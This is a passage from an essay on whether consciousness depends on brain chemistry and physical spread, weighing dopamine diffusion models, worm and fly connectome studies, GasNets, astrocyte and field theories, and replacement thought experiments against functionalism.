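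Experience can seem continuous, as when red shades into orange without a visible step or a violin note swells smoothly, but this doesn't show that the brain process behind it is continuous. A film looks smooth because the visual system can't distinguish frames that follow one another quickly enough, and we may be no better at detecting steps in our own brain activity through introspection. Even if we were sure that we experience a change as smooth, it wouldn't follow that the process behind the experience is smooth, just as an experience of red doesn't require red neurons.

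A series of artificial brains could store each modulator's level in finer and finer steps, first a hundred, then a thousand, then a million. Long before the end of the series, the steps would be much smaller than the noise, and making them even smaller would not change what the system does. If experience requires true continuity, every machine in the series lacks it, and only a perfectly continuous one could have it. A very large difference, whether a machine has experience at all, would then depend on something with no detectable effect. A defender of continuity can accept this, but could not then find evidence for their view in how brains behave.

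Physicists don't know whether space and time are continuous at the smallest scales. If space and time are discrete, brains are not truly continuous either, and a theory that requires true continuity for consciousness would imply that nobody has ever been conscious. Most people would reject the theory rather than accept that conclusion. The natural way to avoid it is to say that experience only needs a process that is smooth enough, but then a fast digital computer might also qualify.

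A critic of substrate independence could make a better argument using Maley's sense of "analog", which doesn't require continuity. In a brain, the critic could say, more dopamine has a bigger effect because there is more of it, whereas a computer stores a code for the amount and has to look up or calculate the effect. This difference would remain if both systems worked in discrete steps, and it doesn't depend on the physics of very small distances. An artificial brain could meet the requirement by using electric charge, or even marbles, in place of dopamine. But this argument is a version of Block's realizer claim and has the same gap, since nobody has yet explained why an amount should give rise to experience when a code for that amount would not.

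## Whether spread through space matters

A dopamine molecule released by one axon can drift out of the synapse and bind to a cell that the axon never touches. People draw two conclusions from facts like this. The first is that where a molecule spreads affects which cells respond, and when. The second is that a conscious system needs some process that physically extends through it, so a system without one would feel nothing, even if its parts affected one another in the same pattern as a brain's.

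We can test the conclusion about cells by measurement. That conclusion is a problem for functionalists only if no description can include the spread (premise 2) or no other material can reproduce its effects (premise 3). The conclusion about experience contradicts premise 4.

### How far dopamine gets

The equation *dm/dt = r(x) − km* treats a piece of tissue as well mixed, with one concentration throughout. To let the concentration vary from place to place, we need to add a term for diffusion:

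*dC/dt = D∇²C − kC + s*

Here *C* is the concentration at a point, *s* is the rate of release there and *k* is the rate of removal. The term *∇²C* is positive where the concentration is lower than in the immediate surroundings, so molecules flow in, and negative where it is higher. *D* sets how fast they flow.

Ejdrup, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum*, solved a version of this equation for tens of thousands of release sites. They reduced *D* from 763 to 322 square micrometres per second because molecules in the striatum have to wind their way between cells. Transporters remove dopamine at a rate that is close to *kC* at low concentrations and levels off at high ones. From their figures, *k* works out to about 29 per second in the upper (dorsal) striatum and about 10 per second in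 the lower (ventral) striatum.

Dopamine diffuses outwards while the transporters remove it, and the balance between the two sets the typical distance it travels, √(*D/k*), or its reach. The table also uses the same *D* with the two uptake rates from the macaque simulation described earlier.

| Region | Uptake rate *k* (per second) | Reach (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsal striatum | 29 | 3.4 |
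| Striatum, macaque simulation | 20 | 4.0 |
| Ventral striatum | 10 | 5.8 |
| Prefrontal cortex, macaque simulation | 1.5 | 15 |

Around a single steady source, the concentration at distance *r* is proportional to *e*<sup>−*r*/reach</sup>/*r*. With a reach of 4 micrometres, the concentration falls to about 12% of its 1-micrometre value at 4 micrometres from the source, and to about half a percent at 12 micrometres. Most of the dopamine from one site therefore stays within a space smaller than a typical neuron's cell body.

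Each site in the model released dopamine only about once every four seconds during steady firing. In the dorsal striatum, this produced scattered hot spots with almost no dopamine between them. The concentration averaged about 10 nanomolar, but much of the tissue was well below that. The ventral striatum has about a third of the dorsal striatum's uptake capacity, and there the hot spots merged into a background level throughout the space.

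Bursts of firing can overwhelm the transporters. The team made all the sites in a cube 10 micrometres across fire together. With three pulses at 10 per second, no significant amount of dopamine left the cube. With six pulses at 20 per second, which is closer to a natural burst, the volume where the dopamine concentration exceeded 100 nanomolar grew to about ten times that of the cube. With twelve pulses at 40 per second, it grew to about thirty times that of the cube.

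How much this matters to a cell depends on its receptors. In the model, D1 receptors followed a burst with a delay of about 50 milliseconds, whereas D2 receptors took at least five seconds to return to their usual level. During steady firing, about 55% of the D2 receptors at a release site were occupied. Half of the D2 receptors are occupied at 7 nanomolar, so if the dopamine were spread evenly at its average of 10 nanomolar, 10/(10 + 7), or 59%, would be occupied. For D2 receptors, at least during steady firing, the region's average concentration therefore predicts occupancy nearly as well as a map of the hot spots would.

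Details much smaller than dopamine's reach can also matter. When Ejdrup and colleagues gathered the same number of transporters into dense clusters on the surface of an axon, the clusters depleted the dopamine next to them and became less efficient at removing it. The average dopamine concentration rose from about 15 to 30 nanomolar within 400 milliseconds. A model that ignored the clusters would miss this rise, but correcting it wouldn't require tracking every transporter. Lowering the uptake rate when the transporters cluster might be enough.

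### Signals outside the worm's wiring

Biologists mapped every synapse of the roundworm *C. elegans* decades ago, which makes it a good animal for studying how much signalling happens outside synapses. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured calcium changes in the others. They recorded 113 worms and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict criteria, 1,310 pairs were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed calcium levels in the other, directly or through neurons in between.

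The team then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the wiring diagram. It predicted the strength of each neuron's response less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons. Adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the recordings improved the predictions, but they still matched the recordings poorly.

This is partly because worm neurons also release peptides and other modulators outside synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts more than 300 neuropeptides in the worm's genome and 461 known peptide-receptor pairs. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines such pairs with data on which neurons make which molecules. The resulting draft map of "wireless" connections is dense and has no single centre.

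Randi and colleagues tested these signals with mutant worms that can't release peptides and some other modulators normally. The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. In ordinary worms, activating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the wiring model, would not respond. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses were weak or absent in the mutants. A search of the whole atlas found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only outside synapses, and their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs.

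But Matthew Creamer and colleagues later built a model, described in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, that allowed connections only where the worm has synapses, with strengths fitted to recordings of the whole network. When it predicted the responses of new worms, its accuracy was 92% of the maximum possible given how reproducible those responses are. Scrambling the wiring made the predictions much worse, and adding connections missing from the wiring diagram didn't improve them. Andrew Leifer, who led the research behind both papers, told The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

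So the poor predictions of 2023 are weak evidence that signals outside synapses dominate, because a better model of the synapses removed most of the error. But the later result doesn't invalidate the RID experiment. Neurons in the worm's head are usually only a few synapses apart, so a fitted model may wrongly represent a peptide's effect as the effect of a chain of synapses. Removing the peptides is a more direct test, and in RID's case it removed the responses. Creamer told the magazine that wireless signalling may be very important for any individual connection.

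The differences between the worm's wiring and its signals also don't show that distance matters. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, found that the wiring and the measured signals are organised differently. According to The Transmitter, groups of neurons that are wired together mostly don't match the groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. But Randi and colleagues note that peptides may work so well in *C. elegans* because it is so small. If a peptide can reach most of the head, the neurons that respond are the ones with the right receptor, and someone copying the worm would need a list of each neuron's receptors more than a map of the fluid.

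### The cost for a whole brain

In larger brains, distance matters, so a simulation has to divide the tissue into small cubes and track the concentration in each. Ejdrup and colleagues tried cubes from 0.1 to 2 micrometres across and decided that 1 micrometre was good enough. At that size, most concentrations differed by less than 2% from those on a finer grid, and larger errors appeared only right beside a release.

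A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> cubic micrometres, so a 1-micrometre grid needs that many cubes for each substance. The simplest method of solving the diffusion equation also needs short time steps, because errors keep growing if a step lasts longer than *h*²/6*D*, where *h* is the width of a cube and *D* is the diffusion coefficient. For 1-micrometre cubes, the limit is about half a millisecond, or roughly 1,900 steps per simulated second. Simulating one substance for one second therefore takes about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> updates.

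| Width of each cube | Cubes in a human brain | Steps per simulated second | Updates per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nanometres | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4.8 million | 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 0.1 micrometres | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 190,000 | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 1 micrometre | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,900 | 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 10 micrometres | 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 19 | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

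Making the cubes ten times wider cuts the work by a factor of 100,000, because there are a thousand times fewer cubes and a hundred times fewer steps.

Suppose each update takes ten arithmetic operations. An exascale supercomputer, which performs about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, would need at least 20 seconds to simulate one second of one modulator on the 1-micrometre grid, and about 5 petabytes of memory to hold the concentrations. Simulating dozens of modulators would multiply both figures, and the estimate leaves out receptors, astrocytes and neurons. These demands are large but not absurd, and cleverer methods could reduce them by taking longer time steps or using small cubes only near a release.

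Ejdrup and colleagues used the 20-nanometre grid around a single swelling on an axon, to model the transporter clusters. Using it for a whole brain would take over 300 million times as much computation as the 1-micrometre grid. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* warns that differences of many orders of magnitude can add up until the laws of nature rule out a simulation in the time and space available. That could be true of a simulation that followed every molecule. For diffusion alone, it depends on how fine a grid the cells require, and the dopamine results suggest that this varies between brain regions. A 10-micrometre cube is wider than dopamine's reach in the striatum and would blur the hot spots there together, but it is slightly narrower than dopamine's reach in the prefrontal cortex.

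### Neighbours without distance

When a computer solves the diffusion equation on a grid, each cube's concentration changes according to

*dC<sub>i</sub>/dt = (D/h²) Σ (C<sub>j</sub> − C<sub>i</sub>) − kC<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub>*

where the sum runs over the six neighbouring cubes. The position of a cube appears nowhere in this formula. All that matters is which cubes count as its neighbours and how strongly they are coupled, and this is just the kind of dependence that Chalmers's automata describe.

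We could therefore build the grid out of water tanks joined by pipes, with the water level in each tank representing a concentration. If the pipes let water through at the right rates, we could arrange the tanks in any order and the levels would still rise and fall as the concentrations do in tissue. Diffusion in a brain depends on distance because molecules have to pass through the places in between, but the connections in another system can reproduce the effect of distance.

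Robot controllers called GasNets take this further, since their gas exists only in a program. *Better Living Through Chemistry* (Husbands, Smith and colleagues, 1998) introduced them, based on the idea of nitric oxide. A GasNet is a small network of artificial neurons, each with a position on an imaginary plane. Some neurons give off one of two "gases" when they are active enough, or when another gas reaches them. The concentration builds up over time, falls with distance, and is zero beyond a certain radius. One gas makes the neurons it reaches respond more steeply to their inputs, and the other less steeply.

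The team used simulated evolution to design controllers for a robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a rectangle under very noisy lighting. They ran the process ten times with the gases and ten times without them, for each of two ways of encoding the connections:

| Encoding | Average generations needed with gas | Without gas |
|---|---|---|
| Connection segments | 1,305 | 3,305 |
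| Connection points | 970 | 5,340 |

In the lower row, four of the runs without gas had still not succeeded when the team stopped them after 10,000 generations, so the true average is higher than 5,340. The successful controllers also worked on the real robot. In one, a motor neuron released gas whenever it became active. That gas made a second neuron release the other gas, which damped the first neuron for several steps. The first neuron therefore became active once every eight steps, which kept the robot curving gently to the right.

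The gas in a GasNet is a set of numbers in a C program, and Husbands and colleagues warn that the word is only an analogy. Yet the simulated gas changed what the robots could easily evolve to do. This is a small example of what premise 2 predicts, because the program kept the useful part of a spreading signal even though nothing in it spread.

Vargas, Di Paolo and Husbands (2007), in *Preliminary Investigations on the Evolvability of a Non spatial GasNet Model*, also removed the imaginary plane. Their neurons still influenced one another through gas, but the strength of that influence no longer had to fit any arrangement of points in space. Successful behaviour evolved in fewer trials than before. Distance had only been limiting which neurons could affect which. A brain may benefit from such limits for other reasons, for example because diffusion takes fewer resources than growing more axons,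 but a copy could have the same limits without being laid out like a brain.

### Godfrey-Smith on brain-wide activity

The tanks and the GasNet reproduce what a spreading signal does, but this doesn't rule out the view that experience needs the physical spread itself. The disagreement is now about whether reproducing the signal's effects is enough.

The most developed case that spread through space matters concerns electrical activity, not chemicals. Godfrey-Smith thinks nervous systems are special because their cells influence particular other cells through synapses, while the whole system also has large-scale dynamic patterns, such as the rhythms that electrodes on the scalp pick up. These rhythms come mostly from ions crossing membranes in amounts too small to set off a spike. He conjectures that experience depends on the combination of synaptic influence and large-scale patterns.

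Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies, whose brains have roughly 200,000 neurons. In one experiment, researchers moved an object through a fly's field of view and recorded two electrical responses, one with a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second and one slower. The faster response changed with the object's shape and with whether the fly had learned to associate the object with a reward. The faster response was also much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state, but the slower one was not.

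In a later experiment, flies saw a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer large objects, and their brain activity followed the large object's flicker. The researchers then switched on a reward circuit in each fly's brain while the fly looked at the small object. Afterwards the flies attended to the small object more often, and the fast rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

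This links the rhythm to attention in an animal very unlike us, which is why Godfrey-Smith finds it suggestive. But the researchers changed what the fly cared about and found that the rhythm changed too. To test whether the rhythm contributes to attention, they would have to alter it directly and measure the effect on attention. Attention is also not the same as experience, and a fly can't report either.

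His other argument starts from what he calls an experiential profile, the total way things feel to a person at a given moment. It includes whatever the person is attending to, the background, the feel of the body, and a mood and energy level that affect how everything else feels. If the brain has a large-scale state that all the senses disturb at once, then what an animal sees will affect the same state as its sense of touch and its tiredness. That state would have the same many-sided character as the experience.

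Ned Block has asked Godfrey-Smith why, if the brain's rhythms matter so much to experience, we don't notice the effects of electric lights, which flicker at many frequencies and probably disturb those rhythms all the time. Godfrey-Smith's written answer is "Good question." A defender of his view could say that most lights flicker too fast or too weakly to shift the rhythms that matter, but we would need measurements to know.

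Godfrey-Smith requires a conscious machine to physically have such patterns, which conflicts with premise 4 and would rule out experience in an ordinary computer. He rejects substrate independence, which he takes to mean that hardware matters only in practical terms. But he allows that a machine with the right kind of hardware could perhaps be conscious without being alive or made of the same materials as us.

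### One field and one experience

Other theorists locate consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field. According to Campero and colleagues, Johnjoe McFadden argues that colour, shape and place come together in one experience because a field is a single entity. He predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious. Researchers in Earl Miller's laboratory have found that the neurons holding a given memory vary from trial to trial, and Miller argues that the electric field is what stays stable. Fields also act on neurons, so one cell's firing can affect its neighbours without a synapse.

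A field is unified only in the sense that it has a value at every point, and this doesn't make it a better physical basis for unified experience. The air over Europe also has a temperature at every point, but that doesn't combine anything in Oslo with anything in Madrid. To combine an apple's colour with its shape, the brain needs the activity that depends on the colour to affect the activity that depends on the shape. If the field does this by influencing neurons, functionalists can add the influence to their description, as before. If the field doesn't influence neurons, it's hard to see how it explains the unity that people report, because their reports come from neurons.

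Godfrey-Smith's account is better than a mere resemblance, because it explains that the many-sided state arises when every sense disturbs the same activity. But this explanation is causal, so it would fit a different system equally well if every input disturbed one shared state, even if the parts of that state lay in separate boxes joined by cables. He needs a further reason to think the activity must be physically spread out, and the gestalt character of experience doesn't supply one.

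Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. When experimenters flash a word so that only the right half receives it, many of these patients say they saw nothing, yet their left hand can pick out the object the word names. Researchers disagree about whether such a patient has one stream of experience or two. Either way, the two halves still lie side by side in the same skull, with the same blood supply and overlapping fields, and this doesn't restore the lost exchange of information, so the fibres seem to matter far more than the shared space.

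Functionalists also have difficulty with unity. Campero and colleagues describe a puzzle from Nick Bostrom that others call the slicing problem. In it, a computer is running a conscious program when someone slides a thin insulator lengthwise through every wire and component, splitting each into two. There are now two computers running the same program, and it seems there should be two experiences. But the insulator added no activity, and it is unclear when the second experience began or how many there were when the insulator was halfway in.

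Functional organisation covers what a system's parts do to one another, but it doesn't obviously determine how many systems are present. A field theorist can say that the number of experiences depends on a physical boundary. But such a boundary is hard to find, because a brain's electric field fades gradually and has no edge at the skull. Some field theorists look for one in the field's topology, meaning the features of its shape that survive stretching. The slicing problem is a reason to think premise 4 leaves something out, but it doesn't show that the missing part is spatial.

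Chemicals are even less promising than electric fields as a source of unity. A molecule takes roughly *L*²/6*D* to diffuse a distance *L*, where *D* is its diffusion coefficient. For dopamine this is about 13 milliseconds over 5 micrometres, 5 seconds over a tenth of a millimetre, and 14 hours over a centimetre, even if nothing removes it on the way. Noradrenaline can change the state of a whole brain within seconds only because the locus coeruleus has axons that run almost everywhere. These axons carry the signal across the brain, and noradrenaline diffuses over the last few micrometres.

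### Feelings and exposed nerve fibres

A more local kind of spread might still matter to experience. In their 2021 paper *Interoception and the origin of feelings*, Gil Carvalho and Antonio Damasio try to explain why hunger, nausea and pain feel like something by pointing to unusual features of the nerves that monitor the inside of the body. Many of these nerve fibres have little or no myelin, the fatty insulation around most fast axons, so chemicals in the surrounding fluid can act on them along their length, and neighbouring fibres can affect one another without synapses. In some places, gaps in the barrier between blood and nervous tissue let molecules from the body reach neurons directly.

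The nervous system therefore interacts chemically with the body as well as receiving messages about it, and the body's state directly alters the tissue that represents it. Carvalho and Damasio think this close contact can plausibly explain the subjective quality of feelings.

The anatomy is a good reason not to model these nerves as insulated cables, but it is less clear why contact should produce a feeling. An exposed fibre has more inputs than an insulated one, and they act at many points instead of one end, but a description can list them all. Many cells in the gut and the immune system also respond directly to chemicals around them, and few people think these cells feel anything on their own. Seeing is also an experience, even though the optic nerve is well insulated. Damasio holds that feelings of the body underlie all consciousness, so he could say that sight becomes conscious only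 against that background, but this claim would need its own evidence.

### Astrocytes as the unifying network

Astrocytes look well suited to combining information. Each one surrounds many synapses and connects to its neighbours through gap junctions, forming a continuous network. James Robertson proposed in *The Astrocentric Hypothesis* (2002) that astrocytes bind attended sensory information into consciousness. Alfredo Pereira and Fábio Furlan developed a related idea in *Astrocytes and human cognition* (2010). In their model, neurons in different regions process separate features, and calcium waves in the astrocyte network integrate the results and support conscious states.

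One problem for these proposals is that calcium waves pass slowly from astrocyte to astrocyte. They typically travel at around 20 micrometres per second, so a wave would take almost a minute to cross a millimetre of cortex. We can perceive a face and a voice as belonging together in well under a second, although the brain areas involved are centimetres apart.

Astrocytes across a wide area can also become active almost at once, as they do when an animal is startled. But they are responding to noradrenaline that neurons have released throughout the area, so the neurons coordinate the activity. A signal that reaches every astrocyte together can make the whole cortex more alert, but it can't carry the information that the red thing on the left is also the round one. The recent experiments on noradrenaline in mice and fish are consistent with this. They show that astrocytes pass on a change of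 state, but not that astrocytes assemble the contents of an experience.

Anaesthetics provide the best evidence for the astrocyte theories. In *General anesthesia selectively disrupts astrocyte calcium signaling in the awake mouse cortex* (2012), Thrane and colleagues imaged calcium in mice before and after anaesthesia. Three anaesthetic treatments strongly suppressed the astrocytes' signals, including widespread bursts that seemed to accompany arousal. At low doses, the signals weakened even though the neurons still responded normally to a touch on the whiskers. The team suggested that anaesthetics may sedate animals partly by acting on glia.

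The astrocyte signals in that study depended on the type 2 IP3 receptor, a channel that releases calcium from stores inside the cell. In 2014, Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy tested mice bred to lack this channel in their astrocytes. The mice moved and sensed normally, showed no change in anxiety or signs of depression, and learned as well as other mice to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. If anaesthetised mice were unconscious because they had lost these signals, the mice without the channel should have seemed anaesthetised all their lives.

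The comparison isn't conclusive, because mice that grow up without a channel may develop other ways of doing its work, whereas an anaesthetic acts within minutes. Srinivasan and colleagues reported in 2015 that many calcium signals survive without the channel in the astrocytes' fine branches, the parts closest to synapses. A theory of consciousness could also rely on an astrocyte signal that doesn't involve calcium. But Pereira and Furlan's model relies on large waves of calcium, and these mice have lost a main source of them yet show no obvious loss of the behaviour we would expect from a conscious mouse.

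## What evidence could decide

The obvious way to test premise 4, the claim that experience depends only on organisation, is to replace part of someone's brain and ask them whether anything feels different.

### Why the obvious experiment fails

Suppose surgeons replace the noradrenaline in a woman's brain with devices that have all of its effects on her neurons, glia and blood vessels, then ask whether she feels as alert as before. If functionalists are right, she does, and she says so. If noradrenaline itself adds something to the feeling of alertness, her experience may have changed, but she gives the same answer because the neurons that control her speech receive the same signals as before.

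A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. Here it is the probability of her answer if premise 4 is true, divided by the probability of the same answer if premise 4 is false. The result should change our opinion by the rule

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Both views predict that she will report no change, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who gave premise 4 a 50% chance before the operation should still give it 50% afterwards, even if a thousand more patients report the same.

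A patient's report that the world now felt flat wouldn't help decide between the two views either. Neither view predicts such a report after a perfect replacement, so the surgeons should conclude that their devices had missed one of noradrenaline's effects.

Chalmers noticed this about his own thought experiment, in which a switch swaps a neural circuit for a silicon one. He says someone could in principle carry it out on him, but there is "no point performing the experiment: we know what the result will be". He would report a constant shade of red. Yet he adds that he would become even more convinced of his view, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute, though not proof. By the rule above, he shouldn't become more convinced, because he would have said and believed the same things if his experience had been flipping between red and blue. His argument depends on how hard it is to believe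 that he wouldn't notice a flip, and that is equally clear before the operation.

The patient has evidence that the surgeons lack, because she has the experience itself, but she couldn't use it to reach a different conclusion. If her experience did change, she would still judge that it had stayed the same.

The operation could still teach us something, because real surgeons wouldn't know in advance that their devices had all the right effects. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the devices work, and a 90% chance that the patient would report a change if they didn't. If she reports no change, the chance that the devices work rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%. This supports premise 3, that another material can implement the brain's organisation, but not premise 4.

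### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed an experiment of this kind as a practical test, which Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Doctors suppress a small region of a person's brain and let a silicon chip take over its work. The person then introspects to check whether any part of their experience is missing. If nothing is missing, the doctors move on to the next region, until the whole brain is silicon. Each chip must be smaller than any region that a leading theory treats as the basis of consciousness, so that experience can't vanish all at once.

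Schneider wants the test because she doesn't trust what a fully silicon person would say. Such a person might insist that they were conscious while having no experience at all. She does trust the report of a person who has had only one small part replaced.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that these attitudes don't fit together. They imagine a brain with an introspection module that queries other regions and judges from their replies what the person is experiencing. One of those regions normally produces the feeling of thirst. If a chip replaces that region and gives the module the usual reply, the person concludes that they still feel thirsty, whether or not the chip supports any feeling. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but the same difficulty arises for any process that relies on signals the chips can reproduce.

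Replacing the brain gradually doesn't solve the problem. Somebody with 99% of their brain replaced is very similar to somebody with all of it replaced, so anyone who distrusts the final report should distrust the late ones too. Experience might fade early, while the person is still mostly biological, but nobody has given a reason to expect that. Udell and Schwitzgebel also consider the view that genuine introspection can't be wrong. A sceptic who holds this view can doubt that the person is still introspecting.

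The test has what has been called an audience problem, because people who already think silicon could support experience don't need the test, and most people who doubt this shouldn't accept the result.

Their objection covers more cases than the likelihood argument, because it doesn't assume perfect duplicates. Schneider herself expects chips to differ from neurons at the smallest scale. If a patient said that half of their visual field had disappeared, we would learn that the difference affected how the brain worked, but a functionalist could explain the loss as easily as a critic could.

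Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the test. A brain copy made all at once might behave normally but work differently inside, for example by passing signals forwards without feedback. Replacing one part at a time could reveal such differences, because each new part has to work with the old ones. This would interest supporters of integrated information theory, who think consciousness requires feedback. They could use the test to check the copy's structure, but would still rely on their theory to infer what that structure implies about experience.

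### Block's harder problem

Ned Block argued in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002) that the difficulty is more than a lack of good experiments. The hard problem is to explain why a particular brain state comes with a particular experience, or with any experience. Block's harder problem concerns creatures that share our psychology but not our physical makeup. His example is Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Block supposes that Data has states that play the roles of belief, desire and pain as we ordinarily understand them, but that work by quite different mechanisms from ours. He thinks we have no idea what would count as a good reason for believing that Data is conscious, or that he isn't.

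Studying human brains more closely wouldn't settle whether the android Data can feel pain. Neuroscientists might discover exactly which brain activity accompanies pain in people, but Data doesn't have that activity, and his own mechanism might or might not produce pain too. Taking him apart would only show in more detail how he differs from us.

The problem doesn't arise for functionalists who think that being in pain just is having a state with the right role. They can say that Data feels pain if he has such a state. Chalmers can't avoid the problem this way, because he holds that organisation and experience are different things and that a law of nature connects them.

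Data resembles us only roughly, so he isn't the kind of duplicate premise 4 concerns. A duplicate that matched a brain down to the level of its receptors and astrocytes would be a much better candidate for consciousness, because it would share far more with us. But its physical makeup would still differ from ours, so Block's question of whether that matters would remain.

### When a replacement fails

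A failed replacement would tell us more than a successful one about premises 2 and 3. Searle mentions that a patient with silicon implants might slowly become paralysed. Chalmers points out that such paralysis wouldn't count against organisational invariance, but it would be relevant to whether anyone could build a silicon duplicate.

Suppose engineers replace part of a patient's hippocampus with a chip built from a description of the tissue, and the patient's memory gets worse. If the chip doesn't behave as the description says it should, the fault is in the chip. If it follows the description exactly, the description has left something out.

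For example, a chip that modelled only spikes and synaptic weights would leave out the astrocytes that weaken synapses when noradrenaline arrives. The engineers could add that pathway and try again. If the new chip worked, that would support premise 2, that a larger description can capture what neuromodulators and glia do. The premise would look doubtful only if the patient kept getting worse however many measured quantities the engineers added.

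Premise 3 would look doubtful if the descriptions were good but many chips failed to match them. According to Udell and Schwitzgebel, Schneider makes a similar point about her test. A single chip may fail because it is badly made. Only a long record of failures would justify concluding that silicon is the problem, and even then some other material might work.

### Changing the chemistry while the spikes stay the same

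A critic might look for cases in which a person's experience changes with their brain chemistry while their neural activity stays the same. Whether such a case would directly challenge functionalism depends on how much of the neural activity stays the same.

Imagine researchers record every spike in a volunteer's visual cortex while they show her the same grey square twice. The spikes match perfectly, but the second time there is more dopamine in the tissue, and she says the square looked brighter. A description of her visual cortex that contained only spikes would miss the difference between the two viewings.

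However, she used muscles to speak, and motor neurons control those muscles. If she said different things on the two occasions, spikes must have differed somewhere in her brain before she spoke. The extra dopamine, or something that came with it, caused that difference. A functionalist would then add dopamine to the description as a state variable that affects behaviour, and premise 4 would survive.

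If the dopamine never affected any spikes, she would give the same report on both occasions, just as she would after a perfect replacement. So a finding of this kind can show that a description based on spikes is incomplete, but not that experience depends on something besides organisation.

The study of astrocytes in anaesthetised mice came fairly close to this design at low doses, but it checked only one neural response in one part of the brain, and mice can't say what they feel.

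### What a fly can do without neuromodulators

Models that leave out the chemistry can show how much of an animal's behaviour depends on it. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fruit fly's central brain from a map of its synapses. It has about 127,400 neurons and 50 million connections. When a neuron spikes, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The voltage then leaks away unless more spikes arrive, and a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. In the model, transmitters only determine whether a connection excites or inhibits. The team adjusted just one number, the strength assigned to each synapse.

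The team tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's base. The team activated 106 cell types one at a time in the model, then used light to activate the same types in living flies.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
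| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types had no effect, so always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. A better measure of the model's success is that it found 10 of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis. The wiring clearly mattered, because activating the sugar-sensing neurons always made MN9 fire in the model with the real connection strengths, but did so in only one of 100 versions with shuffled strengths.

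One of the model's failures may show what the missing chemistry does. In living flies, cells called Usnea can trigger feeding, and silencing them disrupts it, but the model predicted neither effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that these cells signal with peptides, which the model leaves out. When they reduced the cells' supply of an enzyme needed to process peptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. Other failures may have different causes. For example, the model's neurons fire only when stimulated, so a cell that works by inhibiting a constantly active neighbour can have no effect.

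Extending the proboscis is also an easy case, because it is a quick response to one stimulus. A fly that has just eaten may ignore sugar that a hungry fly would drink. The model doesn't include hunger, so it can't reproduce that difference.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a successor that connects the same brain model to a simulated body, with the two exchanging information every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its behavior looks lifelike, but the brain model controls the body through only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. The company acknowledges that hormones, learning and internal states are largely missing, and says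 the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

A useful next step would be to add the peptides that signal hunger to the model and test whether it then predicts how hungry and well-fed flies differ. Success would support premise 2 and help identify the level of detail that Chalmers's principle requires, but it wouldn't show whether the virtual fly felt hungry.

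### Xenon isotopes and anaesthesia

Losing a neuromodulator changes many things at once, as it did in the people without noradrenaline and the mice without brain serotonin. An experiment that varied one physical property and kept the chemistry almost constant would be more informative. Isotopes make this possible because they are forms of an element that differ in their number of neutrons but have the same arrangement of electrons, so they react in nearly the same way.

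Xenon is an anaesthetic gas with nine stable isotopes. Two of them have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus behave like a tiny magnet. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) compared these two with two isotopes that have no spin. They divided 80 male mice into four groups, one for each isotope. Xenon is a weak anaesthetic, so every mouse also breathed 0.5% isoflurane, a stronger one. The team looked for the concentration of xenon at which half of the mice failed to turn over after being placed on their backs, then calculated how much xenon it would take without isoflurane.

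| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane | Xenon needed alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |

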